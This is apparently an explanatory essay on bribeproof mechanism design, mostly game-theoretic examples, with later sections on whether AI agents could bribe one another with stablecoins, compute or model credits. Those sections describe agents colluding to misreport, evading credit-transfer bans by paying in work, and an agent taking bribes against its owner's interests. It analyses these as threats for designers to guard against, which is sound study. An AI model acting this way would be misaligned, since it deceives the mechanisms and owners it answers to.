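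Neither agent's report now affects the other's payoff, but the outcome is no longer always efficient. If agent 1 values its unit at 0.7 and agent 2's unit is on, running both would create a net gain of 0.3, but agent 1 leaves its unit off because it would have to pay 1.

### Two possible costs and one fixed payment

Mihalák and colleagues found a bribeproof rule for some problems in which agents compete for work, although this approach seems ruled out when one agent gets a job only if another does not. In their model, each agent has either a low cost, L, or a high cost, H, per unit of work. The designer knows L and H but not which agent has which cost. The rule pays agents (L + H)/2 for each unit of work they do.

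If the possible costs are 2 and 4, the payment is 3. A low-cost agent gains 1 per unit of work and a high-cost agent loses 1, so the stakes are equal for everyone, as they were under the median rule.

Suppose two agents compete for one task that pays 3. The rule selects the agent that reports the lower cost, and ties go to agent 1. If both have a cost of 2, agent 1 gets the task and earns 1. Agent 2 would also earn 1 from the task, but agent 1 would lose 1 by reporting 4 so that agent 2 gets it, so a bribe would create no gain to share. If both have a cost of 4, agent 1 gets the task and loses 1. It would pay agent 2 up to 1 to take the task, but agent 2 would lose 1 by reporting 2 and doing it, so again there is no gain to share.

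Restricting costs to two values doesn't prevent bribes without the fixed payment. Under VCG, the buyer pays the winner the other agent's reported cost. When both costs are 2, agent 1 makes no profit if both report honestly. If it pays agent 2 to report 4, it receives 4 for the task, and the two can share a gain of 2.

High-cost agents would not volunteer for a rule that can make them work at a loss. The buyer can solve this by also paying every agent a fixed fee of 1, whatever it reports and whether or not it works. With 20 agents competing for one task, the fees add 20 to a payment of 3. Bribeproofness is therefore expensive unless the buyer can require agents to take part.

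The same payment works in a path auction, in which a buyer needs the cheapest route through a network and each link belongs to a different agent. Suppose the upper route uses agents 1 and 2, with costs of 2 and 4, and the lower route uses agents 3 and 4, with costs of 4 each. The rule selects the upper route, agent 1 earns 1 and agent 2 loses 1. Agent 2 would therefore gain 1 if the lower route were selected, so it can offer a bribe of at most 1. If it pays agent 1 to report 4, the result is at best a tie that goes to the lower route, and agent 1 would lose the 1 it was earning. If it pays agent 3 to report 2, agent 3 would have to work at a loss of 1. In both cases, agent 2 can't offer more than the lie costs the other agent.

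On networks like this one, Mihalák and colleagues prove that the payment must be exactly halfway between L and H. Suppose the buyer pays 2.5 per link, each route has one agent with a cost of 2 and one with a cost of 4, and the tie goes to the upper route. On that route, agent 1 earns 0.5 and agent 2 loses 1.5. If agent 2 pays agent 1 a bribe of 1 to report 4, the work moves to the lower route. Agent 1 ends up with 1 instead of 0.5, and agent 2 loses 1 instead of 1.5. If the payment is above 3, agents can instead profit by paying bribes that move the work to their route.

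### Bounded influence and non-bossiness

The halfway payment is bribeproof exactly when the rule for allocating work has bounded influence. Bounded influence means that an agent's report never changes another agent's amount of work by more than it changes the agent's own, and that reporting a lower cost never gets an agent less work.

The condition works because a low-cost agent that reports a high cost always loses profitable work, and a high-cost agent that reports a low cost always takes on unprofitable work. With costs of 2 and 4, the liar loses 1 for every unit its work changes. The briber gains at most 1 for every unit its work changes, and its work changes by no more than the liar's, so it gains no more than the liar loses.

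If each agent does either one unit of work or none, bounded influence reduces to a simpler condition called non-bossiness, plus the requirement that an agent never loses work by lowering its report. A rule is non-bossy if an agent can't change what others get by changing its report unless it also changes what it gets itself. *Non-bossiness* (Thomson, 2014) gives the standard example of a rule that violates this, in which agent 1's report determines whether agent 2 or agent 3 gets everything. Agent 1 always gets nothing, so it would lie for even the smallest bribe.

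Thomson argues that non-bossiness alone is weak protection against collusion, because it covers only lies that leave the liar's share unchanged, and a briber can also compensate an agent for a lie that leaves it worse off. For example, a dictatorship is usually non-bossy, but others can bribe the dictator. In the two-cost problem, the halfway payment deals with lies that leave the liar worse off, so non-bossiness only has to rule out those that leave its share unchanged.

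A rule that selects the set of agents with the lowest total cost is non-bossy if it breaks ties in a fixed order. If agent i works in both of two allocations, or in neither, its report adds the same amount to the cost of both, so it can't change which is cheaper. Agent i can therefore change the selection only by changing whether it works. This gives Mihalák and colleagues their main positive result. In every problem with two possible costs where each agent either works or doesn't, combining the cheapest allocation with the halfway payment is bribeproof, even if both members of a pair lie, and the buyer gives up no efficiency.

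Bounded influence can also hold when agents do varying amounts of work. Suppose a rule divides one job so that every agent bears the same total cost. An agent that reports a lower cost gets a larger share, and everyone else gets a smaller one. The shares add up to one, so no other agent's share changes by more than the misreporting agent's.

With jobs that can't be divided, the condition often fails. Suppose there are three machines, each with a cost per unit of 1 or 2.2, and jobs of size 10, 6 and 6. The rule minimises the highest cost that any machine bears. If one machine is cheap and two are expensive, the cheap one gets the job of size 10 and the others get one job of size 6 each. If one of the expensive machines reports a cost of 1, its work rises from 6 to 10 and the other expensive machine's work falls from 6 to 0. At the halfway payment of 1.6 per unit, expensive machines lose 0.6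 per unit. The lie therefore costs the liar 2.4 and saves the other expensive machine 3.6, so both gain if the other machine pays the liar an amount between the two.

For this scheduling problem, Mihalák and colleagues show that no bribeproof rule with a fixed payment per unit can guarantee a result within 15% of the optimum. They leave open whether a more complicated payment rule could do better.

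### More values, unequal agents and larger groups

With three possible costs, a rule can still respond to reports and resist bribes if agents are interchangeable. Suppose a buyer needs a certain number of identical tasks done, each agent can do one, and the possible costs are 2, 4 and 5. The buyer selects the agents with the lowest reported costs, breaks ties in favor of lower-numbered agents and pays 4 per task, the middle cost. If a lie swaps one agent for another, the pair still receives 4 in total. The swap can't lower the pair's costs, because under honest reports the buyer would already have selected the cheaper of the two (or one of two equally cheap agents).

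How the buyer breaks ties now matters. Suppose it must choose two of four agents to do two tasks, and among equally cheap pairs it prefers agents 1 and 2, then agents 3 and 4. Agent 1 has a cost of 5 and the others have costs of 2, so agents 3 and 4 get the work. If agent 1 reports 2, all pairs look equally cheap and the work goes to agents 1 and 2. Agent 1 loses 1 and agent 2 gains 2, so agent 2 can profitably pay agent 1 to lie.

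With a fourth possible cost, say 6, an agent can gain by lying even without a bribe. Suppose there are two agents and one task. To prevent bribes when costs can be 2, 4 or 5, the payment has to stay at 4. If both agents have a cost of 5, the one with the task loses 1, and it can avoid the task by reporting 6. So no bribeproof rule always gives the task to the agent with the lowest cost.

In path auctions on general networks, bribeproofness already fails when costs can take three values. If the possible costs are 2, 4 and 6, the rule must pay each agent on the chosen route 3, because it still has to be bribeproof when all costs are 2 or 4. Suppose each route has one agent with a cost of 2 and one with a cost of 6, and the tie goes to the upper route. Its low-cost agent earns 1 and its high-cost agent loses 3. The high-cost agent can pay the low-cost one 2 to report 6, which moves the work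 to the other route and leaves both better off.

Replacing a continuous range of values with many separate ones therefore doesn't help much. *Strategy-proof and efficient allocation of an indivisible good* (Ohseto, 2000) shows that on some domains with a large but finite number of types, no rule for allocating a single item is both strategy-proof and efficient, even if it need not resist bribes.

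The two possible costs must also be the same for every agent. Suppose agents 1 and 2, on the upper route, each have a cost of either 1 or 5, while agents 3 and 4, on the lower route, each have a cost of either 2 or 4. The payment halfway between the two costs is 3 for everyone, but at that payment agents 1 and 2 gain or lose 2 from working, while agents 3 and 4 gain or lose 1. Suppose the actual costs are 1 and 5 on the upper route, and 2 and 4 on the lower route.

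- If the tie goes to the lower route, agent 1 can pay agent 3 to report 4. Agent 3 loses 1 and agent 1 gains 2.
- If the tie goes to the upper route, agent 2 can pay agent 4 to report 2. Agent 4 loses 1 and agent 2 avoids a loss of 2.

The rule fails for the same reason as the median rule with unequal intensities: some agents can outbid what others have at stake.

Two bribers can also defeat the halfway payment by pooling their money. If all four agents have costs of 2 and the tie goes to the upper route, agents 3 and 4 can each bribe agent 2 with 0.6 to report 4. Agent 2 gives up 1 and receives 1.2, while agents 3 and 4 each earn 1 from the work and keep 0.4 after the bribe. No other payment resists bribes even between two agents, so path auctions on general networks have no solution for groups of three.

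Mihalák and colleagues find a rule that resists bribes within groups of any size when the work is a single divisible job. It splits the job equally among the agents that report the low cost, or among everyone if nobody does, and pays only the low cost, L, per unit. With costs of 2, 2 and 4, the two low-cost agents do half the job each and break even. Nobody can profit by lying, because no agent's cost is below the price of 2. If all three have costs of 4, each does a third of the job at a loss of 2/3, and any agent that reported 2 would only give its group more of this loss-making work. But a low-cost agent breaks even whatever it reports, so it gains nothing by being honest.

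### Coarse reports are not enough

Letting agents report only "low" or "high" doesn't create a two-value domain if their true costs can be anything in between. Suppose the buyer pays 3 for one task, agent 1 has a true cost of 2.9 and agent 2 has a true cost of 2. Both report "low" and the tie goes to agent 1, which earns only 0.1. Agent 2 would earn 1 for the task, so it can pay agent 1 a bribe of 0.5 to report "high".

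Limiting the reports agents can send doesn't change what they lose by lying, so an agent that hardly cares which report it sends is still cheap to bribe. Schummer's theorem still applies to a rule with limited reports, because the theorem concerns how the outcome varies with agents' true preferences. A rule can therefore respond to reports and resist bribes only if the preferences themselves are coarse.

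The rule can still be useful when costs aren't perfectly coarse. Suppose true costs lie between 1.9 and 2.1 or between 3.9 and 4.1, and each agent does either one task or none. With a payment of 3, an agent gains or loses between 0.9 and 1.1 by working. A liar therefore gives up at least 0.9 and a briber gains at most 1.1, so together they gain at most 0.2. The rule isn't strictly bribeproof, but a deal that costs more than 0.2 to arrange isn't worthwhile.

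### Do AI agents have preferences like these?

AI agents' preferences will probably fit these domains only if someone designs the task that way. Tokens, the units of text a language model reads and writes, are a major cost of running an agent, and this cost doesn't naturally take only two values. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 software problems. One run could use 30 times as many total tokens as another on the same problem, although an agent's most expensive run typically used about twice as many as its cheapest. On average, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same problems.

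Variation between runs matters less than it seems, because a risk-neutral agent would compare a bribe with its expected cost, which could still be either 2 or 4 however noisy the individual runs are. But expected costs also vary with the model, the problem and even the wording of the task. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that cutting a full task specification down to a plain description raised token use by 29.7%.

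Agents also may not know their own costs. Bai and colleagues found that models' forecasts of their token use had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were systematically too low. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* found that the distribution of costs can be predicted with little compute, so a better forecasting method may be enough to solve this. Until then, an agent might turn down a bribe that would benefit it or accept one that doesn't cover its loss.

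Two cost levels are more plausible when a published price creates them. For example, a task may need a dataset that some agents already have and others must buy for a fixed fee of 4. If other costs are negligible, each agent's cost is 0 or 4, and the halfway payment is 2. The designer knows both possible costs, and they are the same for every agent.

The median rule needs all agents to care equally about distance from their ideals, which is unlikely by default. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated models' attitudes to risk from their choices and found that they differed by nearly a factor of four across model families. Risk aversion is not the same as intensity of preference, but intensity is probably not much more uniform. The paper also reports training an open-source model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, then recovering that level from choices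 the model hadn't seen in training. A developer might be able to train in equal intensities this way. But a developer with that much control over every agent could perhaps train them to refuse bribes instead, and nobody has that control when the agents belong to different owners.

Some agents take their values from a language model's estimate of what their user would pay. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such estimates are consistent in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. For example, they checked whether the difference between the stated values of two items matched the payment that would make a person indifferent to swapping them. They concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the estimates. If an agent relies on them, its loss from moving a budget by 0.1 may depend on how it asks the question, so a designer can't be sure that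 this loss is as large as another agent's gain.

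## Does the impossibility hold when agents pay in compute or tokens?

Schummer's theorem assumes that agents can bribe each other with something like money, which they can transfer and divide into amounts of any size, and that their preferences are quasi-linear. Dollar payments come close to meeting these assumptions. Compute and prepaid credits for AI models are less like money, so a useful decision rule might resist bribes paid in them.

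The impossibility mostly holds when agents pay in compute or tokens. The proof relies on an agent that barely cares how it reports, and such an agent will take a small payment in almost any currency it can use. Some currencies even make bribery easier than money does. Schummer discusses only losses in transfer, not spending caps, indivisible payments, idle compute or shared owners, but we can work out from the steps of his proof what each of them would change.

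### What agents can pay with

Some agents can already pay each other in something very close to dollars. According to *x402 payments*, a guide from the blockchain network Base, agents can use the x402 standard to pay for services and receive payments from other agents without a human approving each payment. They pay in stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar. In July 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched a body to run the standard, with 40 members including Google, Visa and Amazon Web Services. A month earlier, Mastercard (2026) had announced a service for payments between agents, some worth only fractions of a cent. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents*, reports that the web infrastructure company Cloudflare lets agents spend from a user's linked wallet and is testing a way for websites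 to charge them per visit.

These systems are mainly for buying services. But an agent that can charge for a service can probably disguise a bribe as a price, for example by selling a worthless file for ten dollars.

Prepaid model credits are harder to pass on. Under OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026), customers may not transfer, sell, give away or trade their credits, and Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024) contain a similar ban. However, according to OpenAI's *Gifting credits in ChatGPT*, some customers can buy new credits as a gift and send the recipient a link to claim them, though they can't give away credits they already have.

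An agent can also get around the ban on transferring credits by spending its own credits on work for another agent, such as an analysis or a piece of code.

In *ClawCoin*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a currency that would make compute easier to pay with. They point out that an agent needs paid access to a model to act, but can't transfer that access to another agent. The currency is backed by a reserve, and its value follows an index of what it costs to run a set of models. If compute prices doubled between a promise and its payment, a bribe in this currency would still buy about the same amount of work.

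*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes separate currencies for AI agents as part of a broader plan. It suggests giving every user the same initial amount, which the user's agent can use to bid for computing power, datasets or priority in a queue. Users might exchange the currency for a compute budget, within limits that keep a crash among the agents from spreading to the human economy.

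In one of the paper's examples, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way, the other pays it in the agent currency, and the first can spend the payment on a request that matters more to its user. This is a sensible bargain if the two assistants are negotiating. But if the accommodation is sold in a second-price auction, the winner pays the other assistant's bid, so it can gain by bribing the other to bid low. A currency that lets agents compensate each other for concessions also lets them pay each other for false reports. Limits on exchanging it for dollars don't prevent this, because both assistants can spend it on later requests.

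### When most of the payment is lost on the way

Schummer allows for a payment that shrinks in transfer. If the payer sends b, the receiver gets λb. Schummer notes that all his results still hold as long as λ is above zero. We can think of λ as the payoff the receiver gains for each unit of payoff the payer gives up. For money sent without fees, λ = 1.

A bribe is now possible only if λ times the briber's gain exceeds the liar's loss. In the three-agent vote, A is worth 0.8 to agent 2, so agent 1 can receive at most 0.8λ for voting for A.

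| Exchange rate λ | Limit on what agent 1 can receive | Can agent 2 bribe agent 1 if A is worth −0.1 to it? | And if A is worth −0.05 to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | No | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | No | No |

At λ = 0.25, agent 2 can pay 0.5, of which agent 1 receives 0.125. Agent 1 ends up 0.025 ahead and agent 2 0.3 ahead. At λ = 0.1, agent 2 would have to pay more than 1 to make up for agent 1's loss of 0.1, but A is worth only 0.8 to agent 2. If A is worth −0.05 to agent 1 instead of −0.1, agent 2 can pay 0.6 and agent 1 receives 0.06, so both gain. However small λ is, agent 2 can bribe agent 1 if agent 1 is close enough to indifferent.

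The rest of the proof still holds for similar reasons. The bound on the jump in the briber's payoff rises from 2ε to 2ε/λ, which still shrinks to zero as the two types get closer. If there are finitely many outcomes, the proof uses lies that don't reduce the liar's payoff, so any payment that arrives is enough. If there are infinitely many, the liar's loss shrinks faster than the briber's gain as the lie gets smaller, so even when the gain is multiplied by 0.1, the pair can still profit by choosing a smaller lie.

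A low exchange rate makes bribes rarer under majority voting. Suppose agent 1's value for A is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, while the other two agents' values stay at 0.8 and −0.9. One of those two can profitably bribe agent 1 in 85% of cases if λ is 1, but in only 8.5% of cases if λ is 0.1.

Losses in transfer protect the VCG mechanism much less, because many of the lies that help a briber under VCG don't reduce the liar's payoff. For example, if agent 1 truthfully reports that A is worth 0.3 to it, A wins and agent 2 owes a charge of 0.6. If agent 1 reports 1 instead, agent 2 owes nothing and agent 1's payoff stays the same. Agent 2 could pay a bribe of 0.5 for that report, and both agents would gain even if 99% of the bribe were lost in transfer.

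For stablecoins, λ is close to 1. A vice president of Circle, which issues the dollar-pegged stablecoin USDC, said in the Linux Foundation's announcement that x402 payments cost a fraction of a cent. Unlike a proportional loss, a fixed fee makes very small bribes unprofitable. If every payment costs 0.01, a pair that can gain at most 0.01 by lying has no reason to lie. A fee can therefore protect a rule under which no lie gains much, but a fraction of a cent is too little for most decisions.

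Payment in work can have a much lower λ. An agent might spend compute worth 0.5 on a report that the receiver would have paid only 0.125 for, which gives λ = 0.25.

### Spending caps and indivisible payments

Companies that give agents money usually limit how much the agents can spend. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* describes caps on each transaction and on the rate of spending, and an agent can't spend more than the balance its owner gives it. Circle and Mastercard also let customers set spending limits.

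No payment cap above zero makes a useful rule bribeproof on the domains that Schummer's theorem covers, because his proof needs only very small bribes. Suppose no agent can pay more than 0.05. Agent 2 can no longer buy agent 1's vote if A is worth −0.1 to agent 1, but it still can if A is worth −0.04. In the population where agent 1's value is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and λ is 1, the cap reduces the share of cases with a profitable bribe under majority voting from 85% to 5%, although several bribers could each pay up to the cap. Under VCG, the cap makes the free lies no harder to buy.

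The equal budgets that Tomašev and colleagues propose are also a kind of cap. They stop a rich user from outspending everyone else at the start, but every agent still has enough to offer a small bribe. A list of approved recipients could do more than a cap to prevent bribery if it excluded the other voters.

A minimum payment protects a rule from bribes better than a maximum does. Suppose agents can pay each other only in whole hours on a reserved machine, and an hour is worth 1 to everyone. If every agent's value for A lies strictly between −1 and 1, nobody will give up an hour to change the vote, so majority voting is bribeproof. VCG is bribeproof too, because no agent's report can change another agent's payoff by as much as 1. If agents could pay in divisible money instead, Schummer's theorem would allow only constant rules on this domain.

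Some of the resources in *Virtual Agent Economies* might come in lumps like this, such as priority slots for running tasks. But agents can get around a minimum payment with a lottery. Agent 2 can promise agent 1 a 0.3 chance of receiving the hour. If both care only about their average payoffs, this is equivalent to the original bribe, because agent 2 gives up 0.3 on average and agent 1 gains the same amount.

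Agents can also buy several votes with one payment. If the three agents face the same decision five times, agent 2 can offer a single hour for all five of agent 1's votes. Agent 1 loses 0.5 from the outcomes but gains 1 from the hour, while agent 2 gains 4 from the outcomes and gives up 1. A minimum payment therefore protects best against agents that meet once and have no trustworthy way to randomise.

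### Compute is worth less to an agent that has plenty

In Schummer's model, a unit of money is worth the same to an agent however much the agent already has. Compute probably becomes less valuable as an agent gets more of it. An agent's first hour of compute may let it finish a task, while its hundredth may only let it check the answer again.

Bribes can still change the outcome of a majority vote without this assumption. Suppose agent 1 is pivotal and only slightly prefers B, agent 2 clearly prefers A, and both have a use for more compute. Agent 2 would give up a small enough amount of compute to get A. If agent 1 wants that compute more than it wants B over A, both gain from trading the compute for agent 1's vote.

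This argument never adds one agent's payoff to another's. It requires only that preferences are continuous and that more compute is better. Schummer's proof for finitely many outcomes seems to extend too, because it also relies on lies that leave the liar no worse off, or only slightly worse off. But he proves the result only for additive payoffs, and the case of infinitely many outcomes needs more care because the proof compares how fast the gains and losses shrink.

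If each additional hour of compute is worth less than the last, the exchange rate depends on who is paying. Suppose c hours are worth √c to any agent, and one agent has 100 hours while another has 4.

| Payment of one hour | Cost to the payer | Gain to the receiver | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the agent with 100 hours to the agent with 4 | 0.050 | 0.236 | 4.7 |
| From the agent with 4 hours to the agent with 100 | 0.268 | 0.050 | 0.19 |

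Agents with plenty of compute can therefore bribe poor agents cheaply, but bribing a rich agent is expensive for a poor one. The difference could be extreme in a market like *Diagon* (2026), a testbed in which AI agents trade work with each other. At regular intervals, the market deactivates the poorest agent and copies the wealthiest. An agent that wants to keep running would value a payment that lifts it out of last place far more than a wealthy payer would miss it.

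### When the payment is worth more to the receiver

Inequality is one reason λ can exceed 1, and idle compute is another. Credits from OpenAI and Anthropic normally expire after a year. An agent that won't use all its credits by then gives up nothing by spending the rest on work for another agent. If the other agent needs the work, λ has no upper limit.

A briber can profitably bribe more agents when the exchange rate is high. In the three-agent vote, agent 2 can't buy agent 3's vote with money, because agent 2 gains 0.8 from A and agent 3 loses 0.9. If the exchange rate λ is 2, agent 2 can pay with compute that is worth 0.5 to itself and 1 to agent 3. Agent 3 then votes for A and gains 0.1 overall, and agent 2 gains 0.3.

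An exchange rate λ above 1 also undermines the special rules that resist bribes in money. Under the median rule with equal intensities, the middle agent loses 0.1 by moving the budget from its ideal of 0.5 to 0.6, and the agent with an ideal of 0.8 gains 0.1. If λ is 2, the agent that gains can give the middle agent compute worth 0.06 to the giver and 0.12 to the middle agent. The middle agent ends up 0.02 ahead and the briber 0.04 ahead.

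The halfway payment for agents with two possible costs fails in the same way. Suppose two agents with costs of 2 compete for a task that pays 3, and agent 1 wins the tie and earns 1. If λ is 1.5, agent 2 can give agent 1 compute worth 1.2 to agent 1, at a cost of 0.8 to itself, in return for agent 1 reporting a cost of 4. Agent 2 then wins the task and gains 0.2 instead of nothing, while agent 1 gets 1.2 instead of 1.

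Some rules with the halfway payment more than satisfy Mihalák and colleagues' condition of bounded influence. If a report always changes another agent's work by less than it changes the reporting agent's own, the rule can remain bribeproof for a λ somewhat above 1.

For example, suppose three agents divide one job so that each bears the same total cost. If two have costs of 2 and one has a cost of 4, the shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A low-cost agent that reports 4 cuts its own share to 0.25 and raises the other low-cost agent's to 0.5. At the payment of 3, the liar loses 0.15 and the other low-cost agent gains only 0.1, so a bribe works only if λ is above 1.5. No other combination of costs allows a bribe at a lower λ, so a designer who knew that λ couldn't exceed 1.5 could still use this rule.

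A market for spare compute would push λ back towards 1, because an agent that can sell an idle hour gives up the sale price when it uses the hour as a bribe. Li and colleagues mention markets for physical computing power and storage, such as Akash and Filecoin, but agents can't sell prepaid model credits there. Bans on transferring credits might therefore reduce what an agent gives up to make some bribes, because they leave spare credits with no other use, and the agent can still turn those credits into work for a voter.

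If the receiver has no use for the payment, λ is zero and the bribe fails. This might happen with credits for a model the receiver never uses, or with an agent currency if the receiver has no further requests to make. But a useless payment protects a rule only if the receiver also can't resell it and the briber has nothing else to offer.

The protection can also cover only some of the agents, since Schummer's argument considers one pair of agents at a time. If nobody can pay agent 1 in anything it values, the designer can let agent 1 decide the vote alone, and the rule is bribeproof. The designer could also hold a majority vote among several such agents and ignore everyone else's reports, which would be useful if their preferences were a good guide to what everyone wants.

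### Agents and their owners

Most AI agents spend someone else's money. In *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts*, the trade publication PYMNTS (2026) argues against assuming that company agents will need their own money. With Circle's agent wallets, users keep custody of the funds and the agent can spend only up to a limit. *AgentCity* links every agent to a human owner, who receives the rewards and sanctions for the agent's actions.

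If an agent faithfully pursues its owner's interests, the owner's preferences are the ones that matter. A bribe paid to the owner then works like any other bribe in money. The agent doesn't need to value dollars or compute for itself, as long as it takes the payment into account when it decides how to vote on the owner's behalf.

An agent's preferences may also differ from its owner's. Suppose A is worth −0.9 to agent 3's owner, but the agent barely cares about the vote and wants more compute to finish another task. Agent 2 could then bribe it with very little compute, and the owner would lose 0.9. The bribe needed depends on how much whoever controls the report loses by lying. So even if a designer has checked that the owners' preferences suit the median rule, the agents' preferences may not.

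An agent can't act without paid access to a model, so almost any goal gives it some use for more compute. But it may still not lie to get more. If an agent values compute only when it serves the owner's instructions, a briber has to offer something the owner wants.

Agents with the same owner may not need bribes. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both work for a company that wants to maximize their total payoff. A is worth −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7 to the company, so agent 1 votes for A without payment. Spending caps and low exchange rates don't change this.

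Schummer's theorem still applies to two agents with the same owner, even if they have no way to pay each other. With money, his condition requires that no lie by one agent raises a pair's total payoff. The same condition is needed to keep an agent honest when it values its partner's payoff as much as its own. The owner can also have both agents lie at once, and protecting against this requires strong bribeproofness, which covers joint lies. An owner with three agents can act as a coalition of three, which defeats the halfway payment in path auctions.

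If all the agents have one owner and care only about that owner's total payoff, they have no reason to bribe each other. But some designs give agents in the same system separate interests. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents bid for the right to take the next action. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward its own action earns. An agent can therefore profit by leaving the task in a state from which others will pay to continue, so successful sequences of actions make their contributors richer. If the system allows side payments, however, separate wealth also gives a high bidder a reason to pay a rival to stay out of the auction.

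Compute can also change what an agent wants. Suppose agent 1 receives some compute before the vote and uses it to study the two options. If it finds that A is worth 0.2 to it rather than −0.1, it votes for A honestly. If it finds that A is worth −0.5, the payment may no longer cover its loss. Schummer's definition of a bribe doesn't fit either case well, because it assumes that a payment doesn't change an agent's type.

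The outcome of the vote can also change the value of compute. Suppose agent 2 will have to run project A if A wins. An hour of compute is worth 0.1 to agent 2 before the vote, while its machines are idle, but 1 once A has won. A is worth 0.8 to agent 2, so it would not promise agent 1 an hour after the vote. It could still offer several idle hours before the vote, if it trusted agent 1 to vote for A afterwards.

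## Can agents divide a resource without bribes when the resource is also the bribe?

So far, agents have reported preferences about one thing and paid each other in another. Suppose instead that three agents share 12 GPU-hours (hours of use on the chips that run most AI models) and can pay each other only in those hours. A useful rule can then resist bribes, because a briber has to give up some of the hours it wants more of.

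Economists call this the division problem. A rule splits a fixed amount of one good, and each agent cares only about its own share. Preferences are single-peaked, meaning each agent has one ideal amount and likes its share less the further it is from that amount in either direction. There is no free disposal, so the rule must hand out all 12 hours even if the agents want fewer in total, and the agents can't throw any away. A bribe is a number of hours that one agent gives another after the division in return for a false report.

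An agent may want less compute than it could get. Massó and Neme (2007), in *Bribe-proof Rules in the Division Problem*, give one reason: the good may have a fixed price. If an agent pays for every hour it receives, and a sixth hour would add less value to its work than it costs, its ideal is five hours.

### The uniform rule

The uniform rule gives each agent its ideal amount, subject to a common limit c. If the ideals add up to more than the total available, c is a maximum, and an agent with ideal pᵢ receives min(pᵢ, c). If they add up to less, c is a minimum, and the agent receives max(pᵢ, c). In both cases, c is the number that makes the shares add up to the total.

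Suppose the three agents' ideals are 2, 5 and 9 hours. They add up to 16, but only 12 hours are available, so a common limit of 5 reduces the shares to 2, 5 and 5. If the ideals were 1, 2 and 6, 3 hours would be left over, so a common minimum of 3 would raise the shares to 3, 3 and 6.

When the agents' ideals are 2, 5 and 9, only agent 3 has a reason to offer a bribe. The table shows what it could get if one of the others made a false report.

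| Reports | Agent 1's share | Agent 2's share | Agent 3's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent 1 reports 0 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Agent 2 reports 3 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Agent 1 reports 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If agent 1 reports 0, agent 3 gets two more hours, but agents 1 and 3 still hold 7 hours between them. Agent 3 would have to return both hours to make up for agent 1's loss. Similarly, agents 2 and 3 hold 10 hours between them whether or not agent 2 gives a low report. These lies only move hours within the pair, so the pair has no gain to share.

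In the last row, agent 1 reports 6, which raises the combined total of agents 1 and 3 from 7 to 8 hours at agent 2's expense. Agent 1 can then pass two hours to agent 3, which ends up with 6 instead of 5. But agent 1 is left with the 2 hours it would have had anyway, which is already the amount it most prefers. Schummer's definition requires both parties to gain, so this deal doesn't count as a bribe.

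When both members of a pair get fewer hours than they want, they can't take any from the third agent. If agent 2's ideal were 8 instead of 5, the shares would still be 2, 5 and 5. Whether agent 2 reported 8 or 12, the limit would keep its share at 5 hours. If it reported 4, agent 3 would get the hour it gave up.

*A Maximal Domain for the Existence of Bribe-proof Rules* (Wakayama, 2006) proves that this holds in general. When hours are scarce, an agent that is short can't raise its share by reporting more, and if it reports less, nobody else loses hours. A pair therefore can't increase its total hours, which it would need to do for both members to be better off. The same argument works in reverse when there are too many hours.

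### Rules that favour some agents

The uniform rule is also the only bribeproof rule that treats equals equally, meaning that two agents with the same preferences always get shares they like equally. Wakayama derives this from an earlier theorem by Ching, which singles out the uniform rule among efficient and strategy-proof rules. A rule is efficient if no other division would make one agent better off without making another worse off. A bribeproof rule must be efficient because, if one agent had too many hours and another too few, they could trade without anyone lying, and the definition counts such a trade as a bribe. *Bribe-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Wakayama, 2017) also gives necessary and sufficient conditions for any rule to be bribeproof, including rules that treat equals differently.

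Massó and Neme answer a similar question for bribes within groups of any size. They count an arrangement as a bribe only if every agent that lies strictly gains and no other member of the group loses. They prove that a rule is bribeproof in this sense exactly when it is efficient, strategy-proof and weakly replacement monotonic. A rule is replacement monotonic if nobody else's share rises when an agent changes its report and gets at least as much as before. The weak version makes an exception when the agent gets exactly its reported ideal both before and after the change.

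A rule for three agents shows why the first two conditions aren't enough. Agents 2 and 3 take what they want in turn, and agent 1 gets whatever is left. Agent 2 goes first if agent 1 reports that it would rather have nothing than all 12 hours, and agent 3 goes first otherwise. This rule is efficient and strategy-proof.

Suppose agents 2 and 3 each want all 12 hours. Agent 1 wants 6, but would rather have none than 12. If everyone is honest, agent 2 gets everything. If agent 1 claims that it would rather have 12 than none, agent 3 gets everything and can give agent 1 half, leaving each of them with 6 hours instead of none. Weak replacement monotonicity rules this out. Agent 1's assigned share is zero under both reports, so changing its report may not change the others' shares.

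The exception in the weak version allows some odd rules. Suppose agent 1 always gets its ideal amount, and its report also determines which of the others goes next. If agent 1 wants 3 hours and the others want all 12, agents 1, 2 and 3 get either 3, 9 and 0 hours or 3, 0 and 9. Agent 3 would bribe agent 1 to let it go before agent 2. The rule is bribeproof only because agent 3 has nothing but hours to offer, and agent 1 already has exactly as many as it wants.

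Pooling doesn't help bribers under Massó and Neme's three conditions, although it defeats the median rule and the halfway payment. Suppose hours are scarce and a group pays one of its members to lie. For the bribe to work, the liar must gain hours and nobody else in the group can lose any, so the group needs more hours in total. But lying can only lower a short agent's share or leave it unchanged, and weak replacement monotonicity then ensures that no outsider loses hours, so the group has no extra hours to share. Massó and Neme also show that a rule that resists every bribe with one liar also resists bribes with several.

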